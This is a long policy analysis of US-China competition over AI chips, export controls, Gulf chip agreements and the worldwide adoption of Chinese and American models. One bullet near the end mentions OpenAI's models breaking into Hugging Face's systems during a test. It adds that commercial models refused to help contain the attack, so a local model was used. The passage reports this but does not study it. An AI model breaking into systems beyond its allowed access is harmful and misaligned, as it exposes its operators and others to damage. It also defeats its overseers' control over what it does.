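CNAS argues that Chinese developers can move away from Nvidia, and its best evidence is that American developers did so without any political pressure. Google once depended on Nvidia and now trains its Gemini models on chips it designed itself. Anthropic moved most of its work to chips from Amazon and Google, though it still uses some of Nvidia's.

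The comparison shows that a developer can leave CUDA, but it makes Huawei look like a better alternative than it is. TSMC makes Google's and Amazon's chips, and both companies can buy as much Korean memory as they can get. Huawei can't do either. Google also spent about a decade developing its chips and had its own large services to run on them. A Chinese developer that left Nvidia in 2026 would be moving to slower chips that are hard to get, so the move would be harder for it than it was for Anthropic.

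CNAS also doubts that exporters can keep the rule's promise not to delay American orders. It notes that TSMC's chief executive had called the company's most advanced capacity "about three times short" of demand, and that SK Hynix, which has about 60% of the HBM market, had sold everything it could make in 2026.

Beijing can also stop any dependence before it builds up. In July 2026, it set terms that more or less limited purchases to chips for training, and only until China had its own. A buyer on those terms gets most of the benefit of the compute without becoming very dependent.

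### What Congress has tried

Members of both parties have tried to take some of these decisions away from the president. None of the three bills below had become law by early December 2026.

The GAIN AI Act would make chip companies offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries of concern. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final version that December. Nvidia lobbied against it, while Microsoft and Amazon, which would have been among the first customers offered chips, supported it. Nvidia still lists the act as a business risk and says the act could let private Americans "review and overturn" licensing decisions.

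The act might have stopped fewer H200 sales than its supporters hoped, because American companies mostly want newer chips and many would have declined the H200s offered to them. The real competition is over memory and factory capacity, which buyers of finished chips don't see. The January 2026 rule adopted the act's principle and extended it to factory capacity, but it let exporters vouch for their own compliance.

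Representative Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, shortly after the H200 announcement. The bill would treat advanced chips somewhat like weapons by requiring the administration to notify Congress before licensing a sale to China or another adversary, and giving Congress 30 days to block it. It would also ban sales of Blackwell chips for two years. Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, over David Sacks's objections.

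The power to block a sale is hard to use. Congress has had a similar power over major arms sales for decades but has never blocked one with it, because the president can veto the resolution and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. The requirement to notify Congress might matter more, since the government doesn't normally publish export licenses and the public has learned about the H200 approvals mainly from reporters.

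A third bill, the SAFE Chips Act, would have kept the rules from before the H200 decision in place for 30 months. The defense bill now before Congress would reportedly ban Blackwell sales for 18 months but wouldn't cover the H200, which is a generation older. In that form, the ban would limit how far a future president could go but leave this president's H200 decision in place.

### What do the sales say about dependence?

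Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. By late October 2026, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, or about $110,000 per chip. The price has risen partly because memory became much more expensive everywhere in 2026, but sellers couldn't ask that much if buyers had a good substitute. Small numbers of H200s have also reached the mainland through middlemen.

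ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and don't need an American license. At list price, the orders are worth over $35 billion, about 15 times Nvidia's H200 sales in its best quarter. If the cards arrive, a large part of Chinese AI will keep running on CUDA regardless of H200 sales. But Nvidia's large H20 orders in 2025 never turned into sales.

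The Chinese government is willing to make its companies do without at least some Nvidia chips. Sacks had argued that selling the chips to China would hold back Huawei, but in December 2025, days after Trump's announcement, he told Bloomberg that China was rejecting them because it wanted independence in semiconductors. Beijing's conditions let companies use H200s for training, where Huawei's chips have done worst, but steered them to Chinese chips for running models, which suggests it thinks independence is possible there.

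None of this tests whether buying American chips makes a country dependent on them, because so few reached China. Lutnick's theory was about Chinese developers with plenty of Nvidia chips. Testing it would require giving some developers a steady supply for several years and comparing how much work they and the others moved to Huawei. The companies that received 10,000 H200s each could be a small version of that experiment, but they are hard to compare with the others because they are the largest and richest and also rent chips abroad.

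The low sales also have too many possible causes. The H20 was a weak chip. Huawei's products improved between the two offers, though the company couldn't make enough of them. American lawmakers were proposing to put location trackers in exported chips, which gave Chinese officials a plausible reason to worry about security. Chinese companies could rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia or buy smuggled ones, so they could keep using CUDA without appearing in Nvidia's licensed sales.

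The United States was also an unreliable supplier. It changed its terms four times between April and December 2025. A data center takes a year or more to plan and build, and its owner needs to know that replacement chips will be available. Even a Chinese company with no interest in Huawei and no pressure from Beijing would have had good reason to look for a second supplier.

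## How do the United States and China promote their AI abroad?

The American government mostly helps private companies sell abroad. It grants export licenses, introduces companies to foreign ministries and refers them to public lenders. The Chinese government lends money, trains foreign officials and proposes new international bodies, while Chinese companies give away many of their models. The United States has promised far more AI chips than China has, mostly to three rich Gulf states.

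### The American AI Exports Program

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which told the Commerce Department to choose packages of American AI and promote them to foreign buyers. The department had 90 days to set up the program, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. It announced the program that October but didn't ask for proposals until April 2026. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as delayed and at times confused.

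The International Trade Administration (ITA), the part of the Commerce Department that promotes exports, sets out the rules in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team of companies that can supply a complete AI system but doesn't need a buyer yet. American officials then offer its package to foreign governments and companies as part of what the ITA calls a menu.

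The program requires each package to cover five layers of the AI stack: hardware and cloud services, data tools, models, security, and applications. A package for a health ministry might include a rented cluster of chips, software for cleaning up patient records, a language model, protection against hackers, and an application that drafts referral letters. The ministry doesn't have to buy every layer.

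The main rules on who can take part are:

- **Lead company:** It must be American, with its main office in the United States and no foreign parent.
- **Hardware:** At least 51% of the value should be American content.
- **Models:** Americans must own at least 51% of the company that owns the model. A foreign open-weight model can also qualify if an American company adapts and supports it, but a Chinese one can't.
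- **Partners:** No member, subcontractor or local partner may be based in a "country of concern" or majority-owned from one. The law firm Pillsbury lists these as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela under Maduro.

The hardware rule is awkward because it counts only value from manufacturing in the United States as American content, and most of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan and use Korean memory. Suppose a package includes $70 million of imported AI servers with 20% American content and $30 million of cooling and network equipment with 90%. Its American content is $41 million, or 41%, so it misses the 51% target. But the ITA treats that target as a presumption and can still accept a package that falls short. Otherwise, the rule might have excluded the chips that foreign buyers want most.

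A foreign company can supply the model or most of the hardware only in exceptional cases, and only in a package for its home country. For example, a Saudi company's closed Arabic model could go into a package for Saudi Arabia but not into one for Egypt.

Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) interprets the call for proposals as an attempt to move American companies and their partners away from Chinese AI. But the restrictions apply to sellers, and nothing in the call stops a buyer from installing an American package and then running DeepSeek on it.

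### What have companies got from it?

A designated package can receive diplomatic support, faster review of its export licenses and referrals to public lenders. Pillsbury gives the example of ExportAI, which the US Export-Import Bank launched in May 2026 to finance such exports. None of this support is guaranteed, and each lender applies its own standards. In 2025, Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* said companies would get federal loans and government investment, so the final offer is weaker than early accounts suggested.

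Companies submitted 78 applications by the June 30 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On November 16, about two months later than its own timetable implied, the department designated 33 packages. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) reports that 19 companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake. Salesforce's package combines its own cloud service and AI agents with a mix of its own and other companies' models, as Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, describes. ("SI" is for "super intelligence", since the department has renamed the program.)

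Designation does not mean that a contract has been signed, and no sale through the program seems to have been announced by early December. The packages had been available for only three weeks, so the lack of announced sales is weak evidence about demand.

A second route opened on November 30 for companies that already have a specific deal in mind. They need to supply only the layers the buyer wants. This may be the more useful route, because a government with its own data center and applications might need only chips.

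It is harder to know whether the AI Exports Program causes any exports. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the program should be a tool of statecraft rather than a way to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. CNAS (2025) recommended concentrating on "swing markets", strategically important countries where private companies may invest too little.

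In its call, the ITA favors markets where American help could change a buyer's choice between American and Chinese technology, but it doesn't limit the number of packages or rank them. If Microsoft uses the program to sell services to a Polish bank that was never considering a Chinese supplier, the Commerce Department can report an export without having affected whether the bank bought American or Chinese technology. To show that the program works, the department would need to record which buyers had a serious Chinese offer and what changed their minds.

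### The Gulf agreements

The biggest promises of American chips came through separate negotiations. In May 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the UAE announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest outside the United States. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company chaired by the country's national security adviser, and the rest would go to American companies operating there.

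The US government has licensed the chips more slowly. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, the first license under the agreement was for American operators, not G42. Tom's Hardware valued the license at tens of billions of dollars and Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales* at several billion, though both cited Bloomberg. The lower figure is easier to believe because the campus's first stage needs about 100,000 chips, which would cost about $4 billion at $40,000 each.

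In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorized up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's best chips, for G42 and the same number for Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. A year later, it announced an agreement with Qatar in *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

| Agreement or license | Chips for the local company | Chips for American operators |
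|---|---:|---:|
| UAE, preliminary agreement, May 2025 | About 100,000 a year | About 400,000 a year |
| UAE, G42's license, November 2025 | 35,000 | None |
| Saudi Arabia, Humain's license, November 2025 | 35,000 | None |
| Qatar, agreement, November 2026 | 100,000 through 2028 | 200,000 through 2028 |

G42's license alone covers about 2.4 times the computing power that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a middle-tier country import under ordinary licenses in three years, based on the 54,000 TPP that Epoch AI's figures give for Nvidia's B300. If Qatar's 300,000 chips were all B200s, they would have the computing power of about 690,000 H100s, nearly four-fifths of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

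But the licenses are small compared with what the Gulf states plan. Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) estimates that one gigawatt takes about 500,000 chips, so the 35,000 in Humain's license would fill about 70 megawatts. Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). That would take about 3 million chips, and the license covers about 1%.

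### Who runs the data centers, and what has arrived?

G42 is building Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). G42 is therefore more like a landlord there, while American companies decide who can use the chips. G42 and Humain have much more control over the chips licensed to them directly.

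On December 8, 2026, G42 announced that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, 4% of the campus's planned capacity, and was starting to test them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* cites an estimate that a rack of 72 GB300 chips draws about 140 kilowatts. At that rate, 200 megawatts could power roughly 100,000 chips. G42 didn't say in the announcement how many were installed.

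Microsoft has been more specific about its own data centers in the UAE, saying in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there and licenses to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. Together, these equal about 26,000 H100s when converted by TPP. Some chips had therefore reached the country, but the public figures don't show how many of the 500,000 a year arrived.

The UAE is revising the design of the 5-gigawatt campus after Iranian attacks led it to reconsider where and how to build important infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Al-Eqtisadiah reports that construction has continued.

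### Are these the right rules?

The Gulf agreements come with security and investment conditions. The department says the Qatar agreement, like its earlier agreements in the region, has strict requirements on physical access, remote access and customer checks, and that BIS will monitor compliance. It described the conditions for G42 and Humain only as "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025).

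The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank that has received large donations from the UAE, supports the sales and thinks they could be a model for other countries. But it wants the department to publish the requirements so companies know what to build. It is right, and publication would help critics too. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether BIS sees customers' names, how soon G42 must report a missing chip, or what happens if it doesn't.

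Several members of Congress have worried that China could get access to the chips through G42, which used to work closely with Chinese companies. G42 reportedly agreed to remove Huawei's equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. This shows that access to American technology can change a buyer's behavior, but not that G42 would catch a customer secretly working for a Chinese company.

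The American-run data centers, where a trusted company controls the chips, come fairly close to what Microsoft's Brad Smith asked the Senate for in May 2025. Microsoft is one of the beneficiaries. With the chips for G42 and Humain, more depends on the buyer's honesty. Customer checks also can't protect a data center from a missile, which is a good reason not to put too much of America's best computing capacity in one part of the Gulf.

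The investment conditions are harder to defend as security rules. The White House said the UAE would pay for data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Qatar's agreement follows a promise of an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, more than five times what Qatar produces in a year, so the figure is better read as a goal than as a spending plan. Investment in the United States may be welcome, but it doesn't make chips in the UAE more secure. The conditions also favor rich buyers, because a country like Senegal can't build a matching data center in the United States, however carefully it guards its chips.

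It is also unclear whose interests the agreements served. In May 2025, MGX, an Emirati investment fund with the same chairman as G42, used $2 billion of a digital currency issued by the Trump family's crypto company to buy a stake in the exchange Binance. The New York Times investigated the chip deal and the crypto deal and found no evidence that one was explicitly offered in return for the other. Even so, the chip deal's security terms are secret, and they are harder to trust when the president's family does business with the buyer.

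### Huawei's chips and data centers

Huawei has tried to sell AI chips abroad, but the known volumes are tiny. In May 2025, a deputy minister in Malaysia said the country would be the first outside China to use Huawei's Ascend chips on a large scale, with 3,000 by 2026. The government withdrew the statement within a day, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. Bloomberg reported that July that Huawei had offered a few thousand older chips to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not closed a deal.

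If the Malaysian plan had gone ahead, it would have used only 3,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, equivalent to about 2,400 H100s. Huawei's shortage of chips at home partly explains the lack of sales, and American pressure probably also put buyers off. The week before the Malaysian announcement, BIS warned companies about the risks of using Ascend chips anywhere in the world.

Huawei has much more business abroad in ordinary data centers and networks than in AI chips. In 2021, Senegal opened a national data center built with Huawei equipment and a Chinese loan. President Macky Sall told the government to move its data there from foreign servers and presented this as a step toward digital sovereignty. Although a center like this can't train a large model, it gives Huawei a building with power and cooling, engineers who know its equipment, and a customer to approach when it has AI chips to spare.

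### Chinese clouds and free models

Chinese cloud companies are also expanding abroad. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, in China and abroad. That September, it announced its first data centers in Brazil, France and the Netherlands. Huawei opened cloud regions in Riyadh in 2023 and in Cairo in 2024.

American export controls hold Chinese companies back. Alibaba, for example, can't freely buy the chips for its Dubai site that Microsoft can buy for its own. In this respect, the controls directly help American companies win foreign customers.

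The controls do nothing to stop the spread of Chinese open-weight models. Even America's main partner in the Gulf uses them. In September 2025, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen and run on chips from the American company Cerebras. An American export package couldn't include Qwen. The ITA's call is less clear on whether a package could include an Emirati model derived from Qwen.

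Free models cost the Chinese government little. But the developer can't take them back or easily see who uses them, which limits their value as a tool of influence.

### Loans, training and diplomacy

A poor country can pay much less for a slightly worse AI system if China's state banks finance it at low interest. Suppose a government borrows $100 million for a data center and repays it in equal installments over 15 years. It pays about $7.8 million a year at 2% interest and about $11 million at 7%. The lower rate saves it $48 million over the 15 years, easily enough to make up for less efficient chips. But AI chips go out of date within about five years, so the government would need to replace them twice before it had repaid the loan. Long loans make more sense for the building and its power supply.

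NYU DRI's *America’s AI Export Strategy* argues that the United States should accept more financial risk in its program and add telecommunications equipment to the stack. Adding that equipment would bring the American offer closer to that of Huawei, which can sell a country a mobile network and a data center together.

Chinese loans have their own conditions. The Export-Import Bank of China generally requires that at least half of the purchases under a concessional loan come from China, which is close to the American program's 51%. *How China Lends* (2021), by Anna Gelpern and colleagues, examined 100 Chinese loan contracts with 24 countries. It found that all the contracts signed since 2014 had confidentiality clauses, and that many contracts let the lender cancel the loan if the borrower changed certain policies. Few of the loans involved AI, but their contracts are a fair guide to how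 the same banks might write future ones.

Beijing has also made AI part of its diplomacy with developing countries. In October 2023, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for every country to have an equal right to develop AI. In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills. The resolution had more than 140 co-sponsors and passed without a vote. China then promised ten training programs for developing countries by the end of 2025. On July 26, 2025, three days after Trump signed his export order, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

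This appeals to governments that want a role in setting the rules as well as a supplier, though ten training programs won't transform anyone's economy. The United States offered them little say in the rules. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN in September 2025 that America rejected international bodies' efforts to assert "centralized control" over AI.

### Which supplier is safer to depend on?

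Some buyers have had to choose between the two countries. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023, "We cannot work with both sides." He chose the Americans, which made sense because G42 wanted tens of thousands of top chips and Huawei had nothing comparable to sell.

Most governments would rather not commit to either country's AI. The Axios article on the planned program noted a worldwide push for AI sovereignty, meaning a country's control over how it develops and uses AI, and cited a $1.1 billion EU plan for AI in European industries. American officials use similar language. In the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), Kratsios promises to share "a trusted, sovereign AI stack" with the world.

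Neither country's offer gives a buyer full sovereignty. A 2018 US law lets American authorities demand data from American companies even if it is stored abroad, so a ministry's data on Microsoft's cloud is covered even if the servers are in the ministry's own capital. Chinese suppliers also face distrust. Le Monde reported in 2018 that computers in the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters had been sending data to Shanghai every night, which China and the African Union both denied. Running a downloaded model on local computers gives a buyer more control than using either country's cloud, if the buyer has engineers who can check and maintain the system.

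The United States can deliver better chips than China, and in larger numbers, but its rules keep changing. Lawfare argues that policy swings between strict and lax partly because strict controls cost American technology companies billions in Chinese sales, and the country relies on those companies to stay ahead. Trump's inconsistency is only part of the explanation. If that is right, foreign customers can't rely much on the next administration to keep a promise of lasting access. Customers in allied countries saw how suddenly access could end when they went 18 days without Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.

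China has been no more dependable a supplier than the United States, as carmakers found when it restricted exports of rare earth magnets in 2025. Huawei also can't promise large deliveries of AI chips while it is short of memory. Chinese models are more reliable in that customers can keep the copies they download, but the next version may not be free. Alibaba, for example, did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025.

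### Where promotion and licensing collide

The day before the Commerce Department designated its 33 export packages, its Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule that requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The department was preparing to sell complete AI systems around the world, but the rule made their most important component harder to buy in five promising markets.

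The two policies are compatible if an American company owns the data center, because the country license doesn't apply to companies with headquarters in the United States. The lead company in every package is American, so it could build a data center in Jakarta and rent time on it to Indonesian customers. But an Indonesian company that wants to own the same machines, and so have the sovereign stack that Kratsios promised, must first apply to Washington for a license.

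Faster license reviews for designated packages will help some of these buyers, but BIS has limited staff, so moving one application up the queue delays another. A local company that buys from an American supplier outside the program could be worse off than before.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned in the rule that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, stricter chip licensing or a lower status in the export control system. This gives Malaysia a strong reason to police its data centers. It also means that if a country buys American chips, a dispute over who rented a server there could affect the rest of its trade with the United States.

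The US government has good reason to be cautious in Southeast Asia, since several of the largest alleged smuggling cases ran through the region. But it was willing to negotiate security terms with G42 despite that company's past ties to China, and it could offer similar terms to companies in Indonesia or Brazil. A Malaysian operator that reported its customers and let inspectors count its chips could then get the same exclusion as an American one. Singapore's talks with Washington about "trusted access" may be a first attempt at this. If the talks fail, local companies can still rent from American data centers or wait until Huawei has chips to export.

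## Whose chips and models does the rest of the world use?

Outside the United States and China, people mostly use American AI chips, clouds and chatbots, but developers who want a model they can download and modify mostly choose a Chinese one. How strong China looks depends on whether one considers chips, clouds or models and, for models, on how one counts.

### Chips and clouds

No one seems to have published a count of American and Chinese AI chips in third countries. The nearest substitute is an Epoch AI estimate quoted in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report by the China-focused research firm Rhodium Group. By that estimate, the United States held 75% of the world's AI compute in April 2025 and China held 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. Huawei has sold hardly any AI chips abroad, so American companies must have designed nearly all of the chips behind that 10%.

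Nvidia makes roughly half of the AI chips installed worldwide but provides as much as two-thirds of the computing capacity, according to *Stack battles* (García-Herrero and Martens, 2026), an analysis for the Brussels think tank Bruegel.

Foreign customers often don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures go by the owner's headquarters, so a Microsoft data center in Warsaw counts as American.

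Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute measured by speed, but Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, using Epoch AI's data, puts their share at about 11% measured in gigawatts of power. Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. According to Rhodium Group, Huawei's CloudMatrix system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's comparable system. A 100-megawatt data center full of Huawei chips would therefore do the work of a 40-megawatt one with Nvidia's, which is a handicap in a country short of power.

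According to Rhodium Group, American AI companies spent five times as much on data centers as Chinese ones in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. It concludes that Chinese providers have been "almost completely sidelined" in AI clouds abroad. Total spending is weak evidence of which providers foreign customers use, because companies from both countries build mostly at home. But a Chinese cloud company that can't get enough chips for its customers at home has little AI capacity to offer abroad.

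### Counting downloads

Most developers get open-weight models from Hugging Face, a website that publishes download counts for each one. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models there. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion total downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million. Lambert and Brand's project campaigns for better American open models, so a large Chinese lead helps its case, but China also leads in other counts.

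Estimates of China's lead over the United States in model downloads differ. A Stanford analysis described by The Decoder put China's share at 17.1% and the US share at 15.8% for the year to August 2025. Hugging Face (2026) puts China's share at 41% for roughly the past year, and Rhodium Group, using Hugging Face data for 2025, puts the US share at 31%. These last two shares add up to 72%, which is too high if, as Hugging Face also says, models with no clear home country account for about half of all downloads. The 41% therefore probably covers only some models, such as recent ones. A separate count of models in their first year supports that reading, with China's share at 44.2%.

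Alibaba gives a much higher figure, telling Fortune (2026) in August that its models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months. Lambert and Brand counted 154 million downloads of Qwen in February 2026, or about 0.9 billion over six months at that rate. Alibaba may be including other websites and more kinds of model. Fortune compares the 3 billion with Hugging Face's figures for Google (418 million) and Meta (227 million), which is not a like-for-like comparison.

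Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches the same small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that downloads a model once and serves a million customers with it adds one. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three-quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had as many downloads as all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese developers combined.

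When Lambert and Brand compared downloads among models of similar size, some American models did very well. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the benchmark number of downloads for large models, while DeepSeek's V3.2 fell well short of it. Much of Qwen's huge lead in total downloads comes from small models that run on a laptop or a single chip.

Derivatives, which are models made by retraining or adapting an existing one, are better evidence of adoption because making one takes work. Chinese models were the starting point for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face count from the summer of 2026 of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. Alibaba, Qwen's developer, claims more than 300,000 for Qwen. These derivatives include student experiments as well as models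 used in real products.

### Traffic, users and money

OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, publishes how many tokens each model handles. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found that Chinese developers' share among the largest vendors rose from 15% to 52% in the year to April 2026. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* also puts the share of Chinese open models above half in July.

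Chinese models have a smaller share of spending than of tokens because their tokens are cheap. CodeSOTA notes that premium vendors charge 10 to 30 times as much per token. If the other 48% of tokens all cost 10 times as much as the Chinese ones, Chinese models would get about 10% of the spending. At 30 times, they would get less than 4%. OpenRouter's customers also like to shop around. A company that uses only ChatGPT or Claude usually buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so its usage isn't counted in these figures.

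A report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, supports this. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* says the report found that open models from all countries handled 20% of tokens but earned 4% of revenue, so closed models earned six times as much per token as open ones. China therefore earns much less from its models than the download charts suggest, but low revenue doesn't mean the models matter less to their users, who benefit from cheap tokens.

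Ordinary users mostly choose American chatbots. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a study for the think tank RAND, estimates that American sites received about 93% of visits to chatbot websites across 135 countries in August 2025. The Chinese share had jumped from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released R1 that January, then fallen back. Chinese sites passed 20% in 11 countries and did best in developing countries and those with close ties to Beijing. Web visits don't include the use of phone apps or, as Conversable Economist (2026) points out, use by organizations that download a model and run it themselves.

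Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, which uses data from the company's own software, found DeepSeek strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus. American services face restrictions in several of these countries, so for many people there the alternative to DeepSeek is a worse chatbot or none at all. Microsoft also estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, which it attributes to Huawei's promotion and to the service being free and not requiring a credit card. DeepSeek's rise supports Microsoft's argument that Chinese technology will fill any gap American exporters leave.

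Rhodium Group reports that the 20 most popular AI apps in June 2026 included eight American products with 1.4 billion monthly users and eleven Chinese ones with 1.3 billion. These worldwide totals include China's huge home market, so they don't show how many people use Chinese apps abroad. Graylin describes ByteDance's Doubao, the largest Chinese app, as competing for domestic market share. Counterpoint Research (2026) gives Meta, OpenAI and Google a combined 3.2 billion users in April 2026 and the four largest Chinese companies 1.03 billion, counting anyone who uses two services as two users.

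Business software is more lopsided. In 2024, 37 American vendors of online business software had annual revenue above $1 billion, and no Chinese vendor did. Many companies get AI as a feature of software they already pay for. The vendor then chooses the model, and some American vendors choose Chinese models.

| Measure | Date | Chinese share | American share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
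| Total downloads of leading open models (Lambert and Brand) | March 2026 | 56% | 35% | Automated requests, small models |
| New derivatives (Lambert and Brand) | February 2026 | 70% | About 26% | Includes experiments |
| Tokens on OpenRouter (CodeSOTA) | April 2026 | 52% | Up to 48% | Misses direct purchases |
| Visits to chatbot sites (Wang and Siler-Evans) | August 2025 | About 7% | About 93% | Misses apps and downloaded models |
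| Monthly users of large AI companies (Counterpoint Research) | April 2026 | 22% | 67% | Includes users in China |

### A Chinese model on American chips

Software such as PyTorch lets the same open-weight model run on different companies' chips. Chinese developers still design most of their models for Nvidia's chips, according to Graylin. Epoch AI notes that the big American cloud companies all offer open-weight models.

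A company in São Paulo can use Qwen through an American cloud provider. The customer pays the provider, which has paid Nvidia for the chips. García-Herrero and Martens put Nvidia's margin on those chips at 70 to 80%. Alibaba, which developed Qwen, typically gets nothing, though some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate a paid license. Alibaba can't read the customer's questions or switch the model off. It decided what the model learned, including how it answers questions about Taiwan, but the customer can retrain it.

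The biggest Chinese models can help Nvidia sell chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which is free, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone would fill 20 of them. An operator would also need memory for users' conversations, and would probably use three servers of eight chips. At $30,000 a chip, the American hardware would cost $720,000.

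Brad Smith's argument assumes that customers who adopt one layer of the American stack will tend to adopt the others, but at present they can choose chips and models almost separately. García-Herrero and Martens think the two choices could become more closely linked, because DeepSeek makes its models work on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, which would make it easier for developers who already like the models to try Huawei's chips. But the same compatibility lets developers stay with Nvidia, and most of those outside China have no Huawei chips to try.

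Some organizations have mixed the two countries' technology deliberately:

- **AI Singapore**, a government-backed program, trained its first SEA-LION language model on Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. In November 2025 it released a version built on Qwen, which it chose partly for its handling of Southeast Asian languages. It had also released one built on Google's Gemma.
- **Coinbase**, the American cryptocurrency exchange, sends its engineers' requests to cheaper Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 by default and can use American frontier models for planning. Along with other savings, this nearly halved its AI spending while its use of tokens grew quickly, according to Rhodium Group.
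- **Hugging Face** asked commercial models for help when OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test in July 2026. Their safety rules made them refuse, so it ran GLM-5.2 locally to contain the attack.

Hugging Face wanted a model that would answer its requests, and Coinbase wanted to spend less. None of these organizations needed to prefer China to the United States to use a Chinese model.

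### Rhodium Group's index

Rhodium Group has tried to score the whole contest by dividing the technology stack into eight layers, starting with minerals, and converting market shares within each layer into a score from 0 to 4. Where a layer has several parts, it averages their scores. The semiconductor score, for instance, averages the scores for equipment, materials and fabrication, which are averages of scores for individual products.

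It compares China with a "G7+" bloc: the G7 countries, the whole European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

| Layer | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Critical raw materials, magnets and batteries | China dominant |
| Energy | China leads |
| Semiconductors | G7+ dominant |
| Cloud infrastructure | G7+ dominant |
| AI models | Parity |
| Telecom networks and cables | G7+ slight edge |
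| Connected devices, such as phones, drones and robots | China dominant |
| Applications and services | G7+ dominant |

The wide definition is useful because it includes telecom equipment, where China has done well in third countries. Since 2018, Huawei and ZTE have made about half of all 5G radio equipment sales outside China and the G7. Rhodium Group expects AI to spread into factories, vehicles and robots over the next decade, and these uses will need networks and devices as well as models.

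However, that verdict depends heavily on which countries the bloc includes. Much of the bloc's strength in semiconductors comes from Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, so the verdict is weak evidence about the United States alone. Rhodium Group openly argues that Washington needs a coalition. The index assumes that coalition exists, so it can't test whether the allies will cooperate. The score would stay the same even if the Dutch government refused to follow American export rules.

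Averages also hide chokepoints. Suppose a country scores 4 for materials, 4 for fabrication and 0 for equipment. Its average is 2.7, which looks respectable, but it can't build a new factory if its suppliers stop selling it equipment. A score based on the weakest part would be more informative for export controls.

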